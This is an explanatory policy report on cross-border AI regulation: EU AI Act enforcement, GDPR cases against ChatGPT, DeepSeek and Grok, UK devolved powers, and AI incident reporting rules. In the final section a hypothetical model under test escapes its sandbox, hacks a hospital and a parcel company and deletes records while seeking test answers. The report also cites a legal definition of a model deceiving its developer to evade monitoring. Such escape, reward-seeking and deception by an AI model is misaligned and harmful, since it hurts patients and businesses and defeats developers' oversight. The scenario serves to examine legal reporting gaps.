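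The Act leaves some room for national rules. Member states may give workers stronger protection when employers use AI, and they may restrict facial recognition in public places more tightly than the Act does. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Within EU procurement law, a government may also set its own conditions when it buys AI, so a German ministry could probably require an outside audit of any AI assistant it uses.

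Criminal law and private lawsuits also remain available. Suppose a man in Hamburg uses the company's chatbot to make a realistic nude image of a colleague. The AI Office could fine the company if its safeguards were inadequate. German prosecutors could charge the man if he had broken German criminal law, and the colleague could sue to protect her privacy and her right to her own image. The Omnibus expressly preserves these options, though nobody may face two criminal penalties for the same conduct.

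National authorities can also oversee the company under data protection law. The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act generally does not affect the GDPR, which national data protection authorities enforce. Germany's market surveillance authority has to refer a complaint about the company's chatbot to the AI Office, but a German data protection authority can still investigate how the chatbot handles personal data.

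## How national authorities in the EU handle the same AI system

Under data protection law, one national authority usually leads when a company's service affects people in several member states. The AI Act has no such rule for the AI systems it leaves to national authorities. Any member state where a system is on sale can act against it, and a safeguard procedure then settles whether the other 26 member states must do the same.

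Suppose that in January 2028 the German firm launches a tool that ranks job applicants, built on the San Francisco company's model, and sells it in all 27 member states. The tool is high-risk, and the rules for such systems will apply by then. National authorities supervise the firm because it did not make the model itself. Officials in Lisbon find that the tool ranks disabled applicants too low and that the firm skipped bias checks the Act requires.

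### From one country's finding to a decision for all

*Article 79* of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy, sets out the national part of the procedure. An authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If it thinks the breach extends beyond its own country, it must also tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and ordered.

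If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the others again. If any of them or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 81*.

| Step | Who acts | Usual time limit | Limit for banned practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the system | National authority | None | None |
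| Correct, withdraw or recall it | Company | 15 working days at most | Same |
| Object to a national ban | Other authorities or the Commission | 3 months from the notice of the ban | 30 days |
| Decide whether the ban is justified | Commission | 6 months from the notice of the ban | 60 days |
| Restrict the system in the other countries | National authorities | "Without undue delay" | Same |

If the Portuguese authority orders a correction on 1 March 2028, the German firm must make it by 22 March at the latest. If the firm does nothing and Portugal bans the tool and notifies the other authorities on 23 March, they have until 23 June to object. If none does, the ban counts as justified and they must restrict the tool too. If the German authority objects on 20 June, the Commission has until 23 September to decide, because its six months run from Portugal's notice. If the Commission upholds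 the ban, the other 26 countries must act; otherwise, Portugal must lift it.

The order to correct the tool applies more widely than the ban. A company must correct every copy it has sold in the Union, so if the firm obeys Portugal, applicants in Germany benefit at once. If it refuses, it loses only its Portuguese customers and could keep selling elsewhere until September, unless other authorities ban the tool themselves.

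### Where the procedure can stall

The evaluation has no deadline. EU market surveillance rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority orders anything, though the authority can skip this step in an emergency. If the bias comes from the underlying model, Portugal may have to ask the Commission's AI Office for information, since only the Commission supervises the model's developer.

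A single objection is enough to send the case to the European Commission. The German authority might object because it disagrees about how much bias the Act tolerates, or because it does not want a local company to lose its market. The Act has no rule for what happens if the Commission misses its six-month deadline. The tool would presumably stay banned in Portugal and on sale elsewhere. Even after the Commission decides, one country could interpret "without undue delay" as a week and another as several months.

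The procedure also requires a breach of the Act, and a harmful system may not be in breach. The assistant that invented debts in Hesse is probably not high-risk, so a national authority might find that it harmed people but have no grounds under the Act to ban it. Until the first high-risk rules start in December 2027, the procedure is useful mainly against banned practices and systems that don't tell people they are dealing with AI.

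### Countries without an authority

A country with no market surveillance authority cannot start the procedure or object to another country's ban. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming authorities, the Commission's list still included only the eight single points of contact (the offices that deal with the public and other governments) that Marcelin counted. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption. There seems to be no later official count.

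The Commission's official list understates progress. By the Future of Life Institute's count of 17 June, nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test high-risk systems before sale. Four of these, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, had no entry on the Commission's list. Another twelve countries had made partial progress, including Portugal, which had announced its market surveillance authority but not its notifying authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

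Germany's law took effect on 29 July, almost a year late. It put the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, in charge of most AI systems that no existing regulator covered. A day later, Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, complained that Austria still had nobody to enforce the Act. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor, although a Danish law had named three authorities a year earlier. Perhaps that law covered only the rules in force at the time.

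When the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus, it said late national preparations were one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The European Commission said in July that effective enforcement would depend on countries naming authorities and giving them enough resources. The Commission can take countries that fail to do so to the Court of Justice, but such cases usually take years.

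Nobody seems to have published staff and budget figures for all 27 countries. A Bundestag document on the bill estimates that Germany's Bundesnetzagentur needs 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts, at a total cost of about €6.2 million a year. This is a small team for the EU's largest economy, though other German regulators will share the work. Smaller countries may struggle to hire even that many. In PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*, Kai Zenner, an EU policy adviser, warns that many governments lack the money and the experts.

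Countries have also divided the work differently. Cyprus gave all of it to its communications commissioner, while Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had named some 15 authorities. In Germany, the financial regulator and the media authorities of the federal states remain responsible for their own fields. Institut für Europäische Politik's *The AI Act in Germany* (2026), written shortly before the law took effect, explains that AI developed or used by a federal state's public bodies stays under that state's supervision. If those bodies include local councils, Hesse would supervise the town council that sent the false debt letters, and the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the firm that sold the council the assistant.

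### What a company could gain by choosing its country

The German firm could not escape Portugal's ban by moving to Dublin, because Portugal's power over it comes from sales in Portugal. But the home authority still matters, because it can inspect the firm's offices, which a foreign authority could do only with its help, and it can object to foreign bans. National law also sets the fines, within the Act's maximums. A company might therefore prefer to be based in a country whose authority has few staff or whose government wants to attract AI firms.

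Differences in enforcement could give companies a reason to choose one EU country over another, but there seems to be no evidence yet that they do. The AI Act's system of oversight is too new, and its most expensive duties have not taken effect. Marcelin notes researchers' concern that national enforcement of the Act will be uneven. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026), who mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021, thinks enforcement is now a bigger test of the single market than the national rules are.

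### The one-stop shop in data protection

The GDPR has applied since 2018. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out that data protection authorities were regulating AI before lawmakers finished the AI Act.

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The main establishment is normally the company's central office in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about personal data. Suppose the San Francisco company runs its European business from Dublin and a woman in Hamburg complains that its chatbot reveals her medical history. The Hamburg authority receives the complaint, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the investigation. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot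 agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote. The final decision covers the company's conduct throughout the EU.

An authority that cannot wait may impose an urgent measure in its own country for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not an EU member, did this in July 2023, when it banned Meta from using personal data for certain targeted advertising. In October, about three and a half months later, the board told Ireland to extend the ban to all 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

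A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority, so each country can act against it separately.

### Criticism of Ireland

Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and X have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the data protection regulator of a country of about five million people leads many of the largest cases. Critics say the regulator has been slow and lenient. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million in 2021 after other authorities objected. It also planned not to fine Meta for transferring data to the United States, but the European Data Protection Board required a fine, which was set at €1.2 billion in 2023.

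The regulator can reply that it has issued several of the largest fines in the GDPR's history and that companies contest them for years. For example, the Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reports that a court ruling made the regulator reconsider a ban it had imposed alongside a €530 million fine a year earlier. The one-stop shop also corrected lenient draft decisions in the WhatsApp and Meta cases, although it did so late.

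It is hard to tell whether companies went to Ireland for its regulator. Google and Facebook opened their Dublin offices years before the GDPR, and low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce are enough to explain the choice. There is better evidence that companies want a single lead authority. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million, after finding that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions and that Ireland's regulator was therefore not the lead authority. The next day, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, a change it had announced weeks before. OpenAI did the same in February 2024, less than a year after Italy had acted against ChatGPT. Neither move proves that the company expected Ireland to be lenient, since dealing with one regulator is easier than dealing with 27.

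A new regulation that applies from April 2027 is meant to speed up cross-border cases. It gives the lead authority 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for complex cases, and sets a 12-month limit for a simpler procedure. It also requires the lead authority to share its view of the main issues early, so that disagreements surface before it writes a full draft. The privacy group noyb, which has brought many of the complaints in Ireland, objected that the deadlines are too long and the procedure too complicated. The deadlines look long for AI, because a developer that releases a new model every few months could replace the one under investigation several times before the authority finished.

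### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted alone against ChatGPT because OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time. On 30 March 2023 it used the GDPR to temporarily restrict OpenAI's use of personal data. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

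People in the other 26 EU countries could use ChatGPT throughout. They also benefited from the Italian order, because OpenAI offered the objection form across the EU, though the age check was only for Italy. OpenAI does not appear to have retrained its models because of the order. The national authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company appealed. By then, OpenAI's Irish company was responsible for European users, so the Garante referred any continuing violations to the Irish regulator.

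The Garante's order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had less effect outside Italy. On 28 January 2025 the authority asked what personal data the chatbot collected and whether DeepSeek stored it in China. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante used the same GDPR power to order them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

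DeepSeek's app stayed available in other member states. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported it to Apple and Google as illegal content because of its data transfers to China, which left the two companies to decide whether to remove it in Germany. The Italian order did not affect copies of DeepSeek's models. The company publishes its models' weights, so a firm in Milan could still run one on its own servers without sending data to China.

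### The European investigations of Grok

X has its European base in Dublin, so the Irish regulator leads GDPR cases about its use of data for Grok. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X suspended the practice within days, and in September it agreed permanently not to train Grok on the posts it had collected between May and August. The case protected users throughout the European Economic Area but not elsewhere. The regulator also asked the European Data Protection Board for guidance on AI training. The board replied in December 2024 that an authority might, in some cases, order a company to erase a model it had trained on unlawfully processed data. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

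In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Several authorities responded under different laws:

- The Garante warned on 8 January 2026 that using such tools on real people's photographs without consent could violate the GDPR and criminal law.
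- The Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.
- Paris prosecutors, who were already investigating X under French criminal law, searched its offices there on 3 February.
- The Irish regulator opened a GDPR inquiry into the images on 17 February.

X had announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user anywhere. It also promised to stop users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. No single European authority can be credited with the change, since it came before most of these investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California were investigating. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the Commission's case as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules.

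Informal requests from the Irish regulator have worked faster. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training models on information that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered about people other than its users. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. Otherwise, if a user in Hamburg let the agent read her email, her colleagues' messages could have ended up in the training data without their knowledge.

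On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission announced that, after it objected, several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents could read. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) does not name the companies or say whether their commitments apply outside Europe. The regulator warned that it will take further action if necessary.

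## AI powers in the United Kingdom and its devolved nations

The United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020, so the AI Act does not govern AI sold in Great Britain, and UK regulators do not take part in the EU's one-stop shop. The UK has no AI statute and instead applies general law on subjects such as data protection, product safety and equality. The UK Parliament can change that law on some subjects, and the legislatures in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast can change it on others. Northern Ireland also follows some EU rules on goods.

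### Reserved matters do not include AI by name

Three statutes divide powers between Westminster and the devolved nations. The Scotland Act 1998 and the Government of Wales Act 2006 each list the subjects that Westminster keeps, and everything else is devolved. The Northern Ireland Act 1998 lists "excepted" matters, which belong to Westminster, and "reserved" matters, on which the Northern Ireland Assembly can legislate if a UK minister consents. All other matters are "transferred" to the Assembly.

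None of these lists appears to name artificial intelligence, but that does not make AI a devolved subject, because a law about AI is nearly always also about something else. When somebody challenges a Scottish act, the court decides whether the disputed provision relates to a reserved matter by looking mainly at its purpose, but also at its effects. If the Scottish Parliament required a teacher to check every exam paper marked by AI, the purpose would be educational and the law would probably stand. If it required developers to test their models before selling them in Scotland, the law would probably fail, because product safety is reserved.

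In *Scotland’s AI strategy could give it the edge*, Elwell-Sutton writes that the Scottish Parliament cannot legislate directly on AI. That is broadly right about rules for developers but too sweeping for rules on how schools or hospitals use AI.

| Subject | Who makes the law for Scotland | For Wales | For Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | London | London | London |
| Product safety | London | London | London, alongside EU rules on goods |
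| Telecommunications and internet services | London | London | London |
| Other consumer protection | London | London | Belfast |
| Equality | Mostly London | Mostly London | Belfast |
| Health services | Edinburgh | Cardiff | Belfast |
| Schools | Edinburgh | Cardiff | Belfast |
| Policing | Edinburgh | London | Belfast |

The devolved nations have uneven powers over AI, for example in policing. The Scottish Parliament could forbid Police Scotland to use live facial recognition, but the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, has no such power over South Wales Police. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the Welsh force had breached privacy, data protection and equality law when it used the technology.

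The UK government's control over internet services gives it one of the strongest British powers over an AI product. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine a service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block access to it. But the act deals with illegal content and the safety of children, so it would be of little use against a model that can break into power grids.

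### Four governments' policies

The UK government prefers to leave AI to the existing regulators of each field where it is used. In April, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that for most AI systems, regulation should apply where people use them (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a minister also argued that existing law does not distinguish AI from other statistical methods. Much of the practical work therefore falls to the devolved governments, which run the hospitals and schools where people use AI.

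The UK government has spent more on security than on new rules. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The Scottish Government published a five-year AI strategy in March 2026. Gibson, Macfie and Tariq's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026-31* describes its aim as responsible economic growth and lists its four pillars: skills, data and regulation, companies, and infrastructure. The strategy creates no legal duties for developers. Steel's *Governing AI in the legislative gap* finds that Scotland has voluntarily aligned with many principles of the EU AI Act, such as its classes of high-risk use. However, Scotland keeps a public register of AI in the public sector, and Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide*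 mentions a mandatory registration rule.

The Welsh Government has relied mostly on guidance, including advice on AI at work written with trade unions and public employers. In Northern Ireland, public money has gone into helping businesses adopt AI, including £16.3 million for a centre run by its two universities. Scotland and Wales held elections in May 2026, so new ministers may revise the plans they inherited.

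### A Scottish health board buys an American model

Suppose NHS Lothian, the health board for Edinburgh, buys a tool that reads chest scans and drafts a report for the doctor. A firm in Leeds built the tool on the San Francisco company's model. Several bodies can set conditions, but most of those conditions apply to the board or the Leeds firm.

| Who sets the condition | What it could require | Who must comply |
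|---|---|---|
| Scottish Parliament | A doctor checks every report | The health board |
| Scottish ministers | Directions on how boards buy and use AI | The health board |
| The health board | Contract terms on testing, updates and faults | The Leeds firm |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Evidence of safety, incident reports, withdrawal of an unsafe device | The Leeds firm, as manufacturer |
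| UK data protection regulator | Lawful handling of patients' data, or an end to it | The board, the firm, and the San Francisco company if it handles the data |

The medicines regulator is involved because diagnostic software is a medical device. If the tool only drafted appointment letters, it would probably not be a device, and the regulator would have no role. Both UK regulators can act anywhere in Scotland without asking the Scottish Government.

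Nobody in the table can order the San Francisco company to repair its model. The data protection regulator comes closest, but it can only issue orders about personal data. If an update made the tool miss tumours, the health board could stop using it the same day, and the medicines regulator could take it off the market. The Leeds firm would then have to persuade its American supplier to fix the fault, or switch to another model.

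The board could try to avoid this with a contract requiring the Leeds firm to give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, but the firm can promise that only if the San Francisco company has promised it the same. One health board has little bargaining power over a large developer. A single contract for all 14 of Scotland's regional boards would give them more.

The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations often have less money and are less able to spot risks.

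Scottish ministers could put some indirect pressure on developers by telling health boards to buy only tools whose underlying model has a published safety framework. This would probably be within the ministers' powers, since it concerns how the health service spends its money. The San Francisco company could comply at no extra cost because California already requires it to publish such a framework.

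### A Scottish ban on a product that England allows

Suppose the Scottish Parliament bans the sale of toys with built-in chatbots because it fears that small children will become emotionally dependent on them, while England allows the toys.

A Scottish ban on AI toys would first have to fall within the Scottish Parliament's powers. Manufacturers would argue that it concerns product safety or consumer protection, which are both reserved to the UK Parliament. Tobacco companies made the same argument against a Scottish ban on cigarette displays and vending machines. They lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2012 because the court found that the ban's purpose was to improve public health by reducing smoking. The Scottish Parliament would have a fair chance of defending a toy ban if it had good evidence of harm to children's health, but its chances would be poor if its real concern was that the toys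 gave unsafe answers.

A valid ban would still have little effect, because of the UK Internal Market Act 2020. Under the act's principle of mutual recognition, anyone who can lawfully sell a product in the part of the United Kingdom where they made it, or into which they imported it, can sell it in the other parts too. Local rules on the product's features, production or labelling do not apply to it. The Scottish ban would remain law, but it would work as follows:

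- A shop in Glasgow could sell toys that a wholesaler had shipped from China to Felixstowe, in England.
- The same shop could not sell toys that a company in Dundee had made.
- It also could not sell toys that an importer had brought directly from China to a Scottish port.

The ban would therefore mainly hurt Scottish manufacturers and importers. A Welsh ban would work the same way. England has about 84% of the UK's population, so few companies would design a toy they could not sell there, and in practice English rules determine what is on sale in Scotland and Wales.

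California has more power than Scotland over goods from the rest of its country. Its ban on pork from closely confined pigs also covers meat from other states, but a similar Scottish law would not apply to pork from English farms.

The devolved legislatures cannot amend the Internal Market Act, but they can sometimes work around it. Mutual recognition covers only requirements that decide whether a product may go on sale, so Scotland could still keep the toys out of nurseries. It could probably also set a minimum age for buyers, because the act generally allows rules on how, where and to whom shops sell a product if those rules do not discriminate against goods from elsewhere in the UK.

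A devolved government can also ask UK ministers to exclude a subject from the act. In 2022, ministers agreed to exclude certain single-use plastics. In 2023, they agreed to only a limited exclusion for Scotland's bottle deposit scheme, on condition that the scheme left out glass, and the Scottish Government postponed the scheme. Scotland could ask for an exclusion for AI toys, but UK ministers would decide whether to grant it.

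Online chatbots are services, for which mutual recognition mainly means that a business licensed in one part of the UK does not need a second licence elsewhere. England does not license chatbots, so a Scottish ban on a chatbot subscription would probably survive the act's mutual recognition rules. It would be much more likely to fail because internet services are reserved to the UK Parliament.

### EU product law in Northern Ireland

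Northern Ireland has a land border with an EU member state. To keep that border open, the UK and the EU agreed that many EU rules on goods would continue to apply in Northern Ireland. Annex 2 of the current agreement, the Windsor Framework of 2023, lists these EU laws.

A change to a law already on the list normally applies automatically under Article 13(3) of the framework. A new EU law within the framework's scope needs the agreement of the UK and the EU in their Joint Committee under Article 13(4). The AI Act falls partly under each rule.

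The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) told the Northern Ireland Assembly that six articles of the AI Act, 103 to 107 and 109, amend laws on the list. These articles apply in Northern Ireland, but they only require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain future rules, for example on vehicles, railways and marine equipment. The department expected "limited (if any)" practical impact. The Department for Transport expected the same of Article 105, though it thought Article 13(3) did not cover that article.

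The rest of the AI Act does not apply in Northern Ireland, but the EU wants to change this. A Council decision on EUR-Lex sets out the EU's position that most of the Act belongs on the list, at least where it sets conditions for selling products or covers services that may affect the movement of products. That wording might exclude a chatbot with no connection to a physical product. As of 3 August 2026, the UK had not decided how to respond, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

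Before UK ministers can agree to the new law, the Northern Ireland Assembly must pass an "applicability motion" with support from both unionists and nationalists, unless ministers consider that the law would not create a regulatory border between Northern Ireland and Great Britain, or there are exceptional circumstances. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) sets out these conditions for an EU cybersecurity law in the same position. If the UK and the EU fail to agree within a reasonable time, the framework lets the EU take "appropriate remedial measures".

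The position is clearer for machinery. The EU's Machinery Regulation is on the list, so the amendment that the Digital Omnibus made to it in 2026 applies in Northern Ireland whatever happens to the AI Act. The Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028. These requirements will cover areas such as training data, technical documents and human oversight.

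Suppose a factory in Ballymena makes an industrial saw with a camera and an AI system that stops the blade when it sees a hand. If the saw is of a type that needs an outside safety check, the new requirements will apply to this AI system, but not to one that only adjusts the saw's speed to save electricity. The factory could sell the same saw in Great Britain, because the UK government lets qualifying Northern Irish goods into the rest of the country and still recognises EU machinery standards there. The government expects few machines to meet the high-risk test at first.

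The Assembly can object to such amendments through the Stormont Brake. According to the Northern Ireland Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Windsor Framework (Democratic Scrutiny) Regulations 2024* (2024), 30 Assembly members can start the process. The UK government then has to block the amendment if the request meets strict legal conditions. Unionist members tried the brake in December 2024 against new EU rules on chemical labels, but the government found that the rules would not have a significant enough effect on everyday life.

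A Belfast company may have to follow the AI Act even if the Joint Committee never acts. If it sells an AI system in Dublin, the Act covers it just as it covers the San Francisco company.

### What the AI Security Institute can require

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government but cannot require anything of developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, adds in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

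If the San Francisco company refused to hand over its successor model, the institute could ask again or tell ministers. If the company cooperated and the tests showed that the model could help somebody make a pathogen, the institute could warn the company and the government but could not delay the launch.

The institute still has considerable influence. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Its expert testing is free, which gives developers a reason to cooperate. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its early access to models has been under threat.

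The Fable case in June showed the limits of this arrangement. The institute had helped test the model, but British customers lost access to it because of an American order, without any decision in London.

The MPs on the committee listed ten gaps in British oversight of AI, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt deployment. They also described the American and Chinese firms behind most of the leading models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". This is too pessimistic, because Parliament could impose duties on any company that sells in Britain, as data protection law already does, although collecting a fine from a company with no British assets would be harder.

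### An AI bill or international principles first

Governments have promised to fill some of these gaps, but no bill has followed. In July 2024, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included requirements for developers of the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that the government again promised binding rules and a legal basis for the institute.

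On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It wants the most dangerous uses banned and the others regulated according to their risk. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on systems that infer people's emotions and a duty on developers, as well as users, to check for harm. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

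Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), he suggests that independent experts could work inside AI laboratories. Burnham accepted that some safeguards may have to start before the summit, but there is no timetable for a bill.

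The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will bring data centres under cybersecurity rules and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

Westminster could pass an AI bill that made the San Francisco company test its models or gave the institute a right of access to them. It would not need consent from the Scottish Parliament or the Senedd, because these measures would mostly concern reserved subjects. If the bill also controlled how Scottish hospitals or police use AI, UK ministers would by convention ask the Scottish Parliament for consent. They could go ahead without it, as they did with the Internal Market Act after both legislatures refused consent.

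A UK-wide ban could remove a choice that devolved governments have now. If Parliament banned emotion-reading software in all schools, the Welsh Government could no longer try it. But a ban covering England would make devolved bans more effective, because mutual recognition protects only products that are legal to sell in another part of the UK.

The new regulator would have to share its work with devolved bodies. Scotland already has a commissioner who oversees how the police use biometric data, such as images of faces. Cybersecurity law offers one way to divide the work. It applies across the UK, but Scottish and Welsh ministers enforce it for their own health services. Parliament could also add AI to the lists of reserved matters. That would settle who regulates developers, but it could raise doubts about whether Scotland can regulate even AI exam marking.

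The UK government would negotiate the Manchester Compact, because international relations are reserved to Westminster. A purely political agreement would not change anyone's legal powers. If the compact became a binding treaty, Scottish ministers would have to comply with it when running the health service, and the UK government could order them to do so.

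## Who learns of a cross-border AI incident and who can act on it

British officials have no legal right to be told about a dangerous AI incident. Neither do most US states, even when the harm occurs within their borders. Existing reporting duties depend mainly on who built the model and where it is sold, and usually not on where the harm occurs.

### An escape from a server in Virginia

Suppose that by March 2027 the San Francisco company sells its chatbot to people in New York, Illinois and the EU. The company tests how well the chatbot's model can hack, using its servers in Virginia and turning the safety filters off. The staff believe the model has no internet access. All times below are Eastern.

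| Time | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 March, 2 a.m. | The model finds a flaw in the test environment and reaches the internet | Nobody |
| 5 a.m. | Looking for the test's answers, it breaks into the Ohio hospital and a parcel company in Leipzig and deletes records | Nobody |
| 8 a.m. | Both victims notice, and the hospital switches to paper and calls the FBI | The victims and the FBI |
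| Wednesday 10 March, 10 a.m. | The hospital's logs lead to the San Francisco company, which stops the test | The company |
| 4 p.m. | The company hears that a patient got a wrong dose while the records were down and was hurt | The company |

Until 4 p.m. on Wednesday, the company probably owes no American state a report. California, New York and Illinois require reports only of "critical safety incidents", which they all define in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

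- someone gets into, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

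The patient's injury probably makes this the third kind of incident, though the company could argue that the nurse's mistake caused the injury. If it is the third kind, the company has to tell three states about an injury that happened in a fourth.

| Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or another suitable authority | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Thursday 11 March, if the danger continues |
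| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Saturday 13 March |
| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Saturday 13 March |
| EU AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Monday 15 March under a voluntary code |
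| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Thursday 25 March |
| Ohio, Virginia, Texas and the UK | No AI report due | None | Never |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the 24-hour rule as part of reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. The Illinois General Assembly's text follows California's closely, but it requires the developer to send the urgent report to "an authority" with jurisdiction appropriate to the incident, such as a police force. The developer decides whom to tell, so it could report to police in Ohio or to the FBI.

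The EU's reporting trigger is wider because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, gives providers five days to report such a breach after learning that their model was involved. If the patient had been unharmed, the AI Office could still have expected a report about the break-in in Leipzig, while all three American states would probably have received nothing. A company that has not signed the code could argue about how many days "undue delay" allows.

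The result also depends on whether the model is on the market. If the company had been testing the model's unreleased successor, it could argue that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. New York's law would probably not apply, because nobody had developed, deployed or operated the successor in New York. The company would still have to report to California and Illinois.

The victims also have reporting duties. Under EU cybersecurity law, a medium-sized or large parcel company must send Germany's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. If the model copied customers' personal data, the company would normally also have to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours. The hospital must notify the federal health department if the attack exposed patients' records. Germany's cybersecurity agency could therefore know about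 the attack by Wednesday morning, before anyone had connected it to an AI model.

Virginia's data breach law requires a report to the state attorney general only if the breach affects Virginians' personal data. The state is not entitled to a report just because the server used to launch the attack is in Virginia.

### Who could stop the model

During the first day, the FBI is better placed to act than any AI regulator. It has good reason to suspect an ordinary hacking crime, so if it traced the attack to Virginia before the company did, it could ask a judge for a warrant to search or seize the servers. A criminal case becomes harder to build once investigators learn that no person intended the attack.

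The state offices could do little with the reports that arrive later. The developer must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that New York's reports must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A report could meet these requirements without explaining how the model escaped, how long the company took to notice or whether it had ignored earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to require such details and to investigate.

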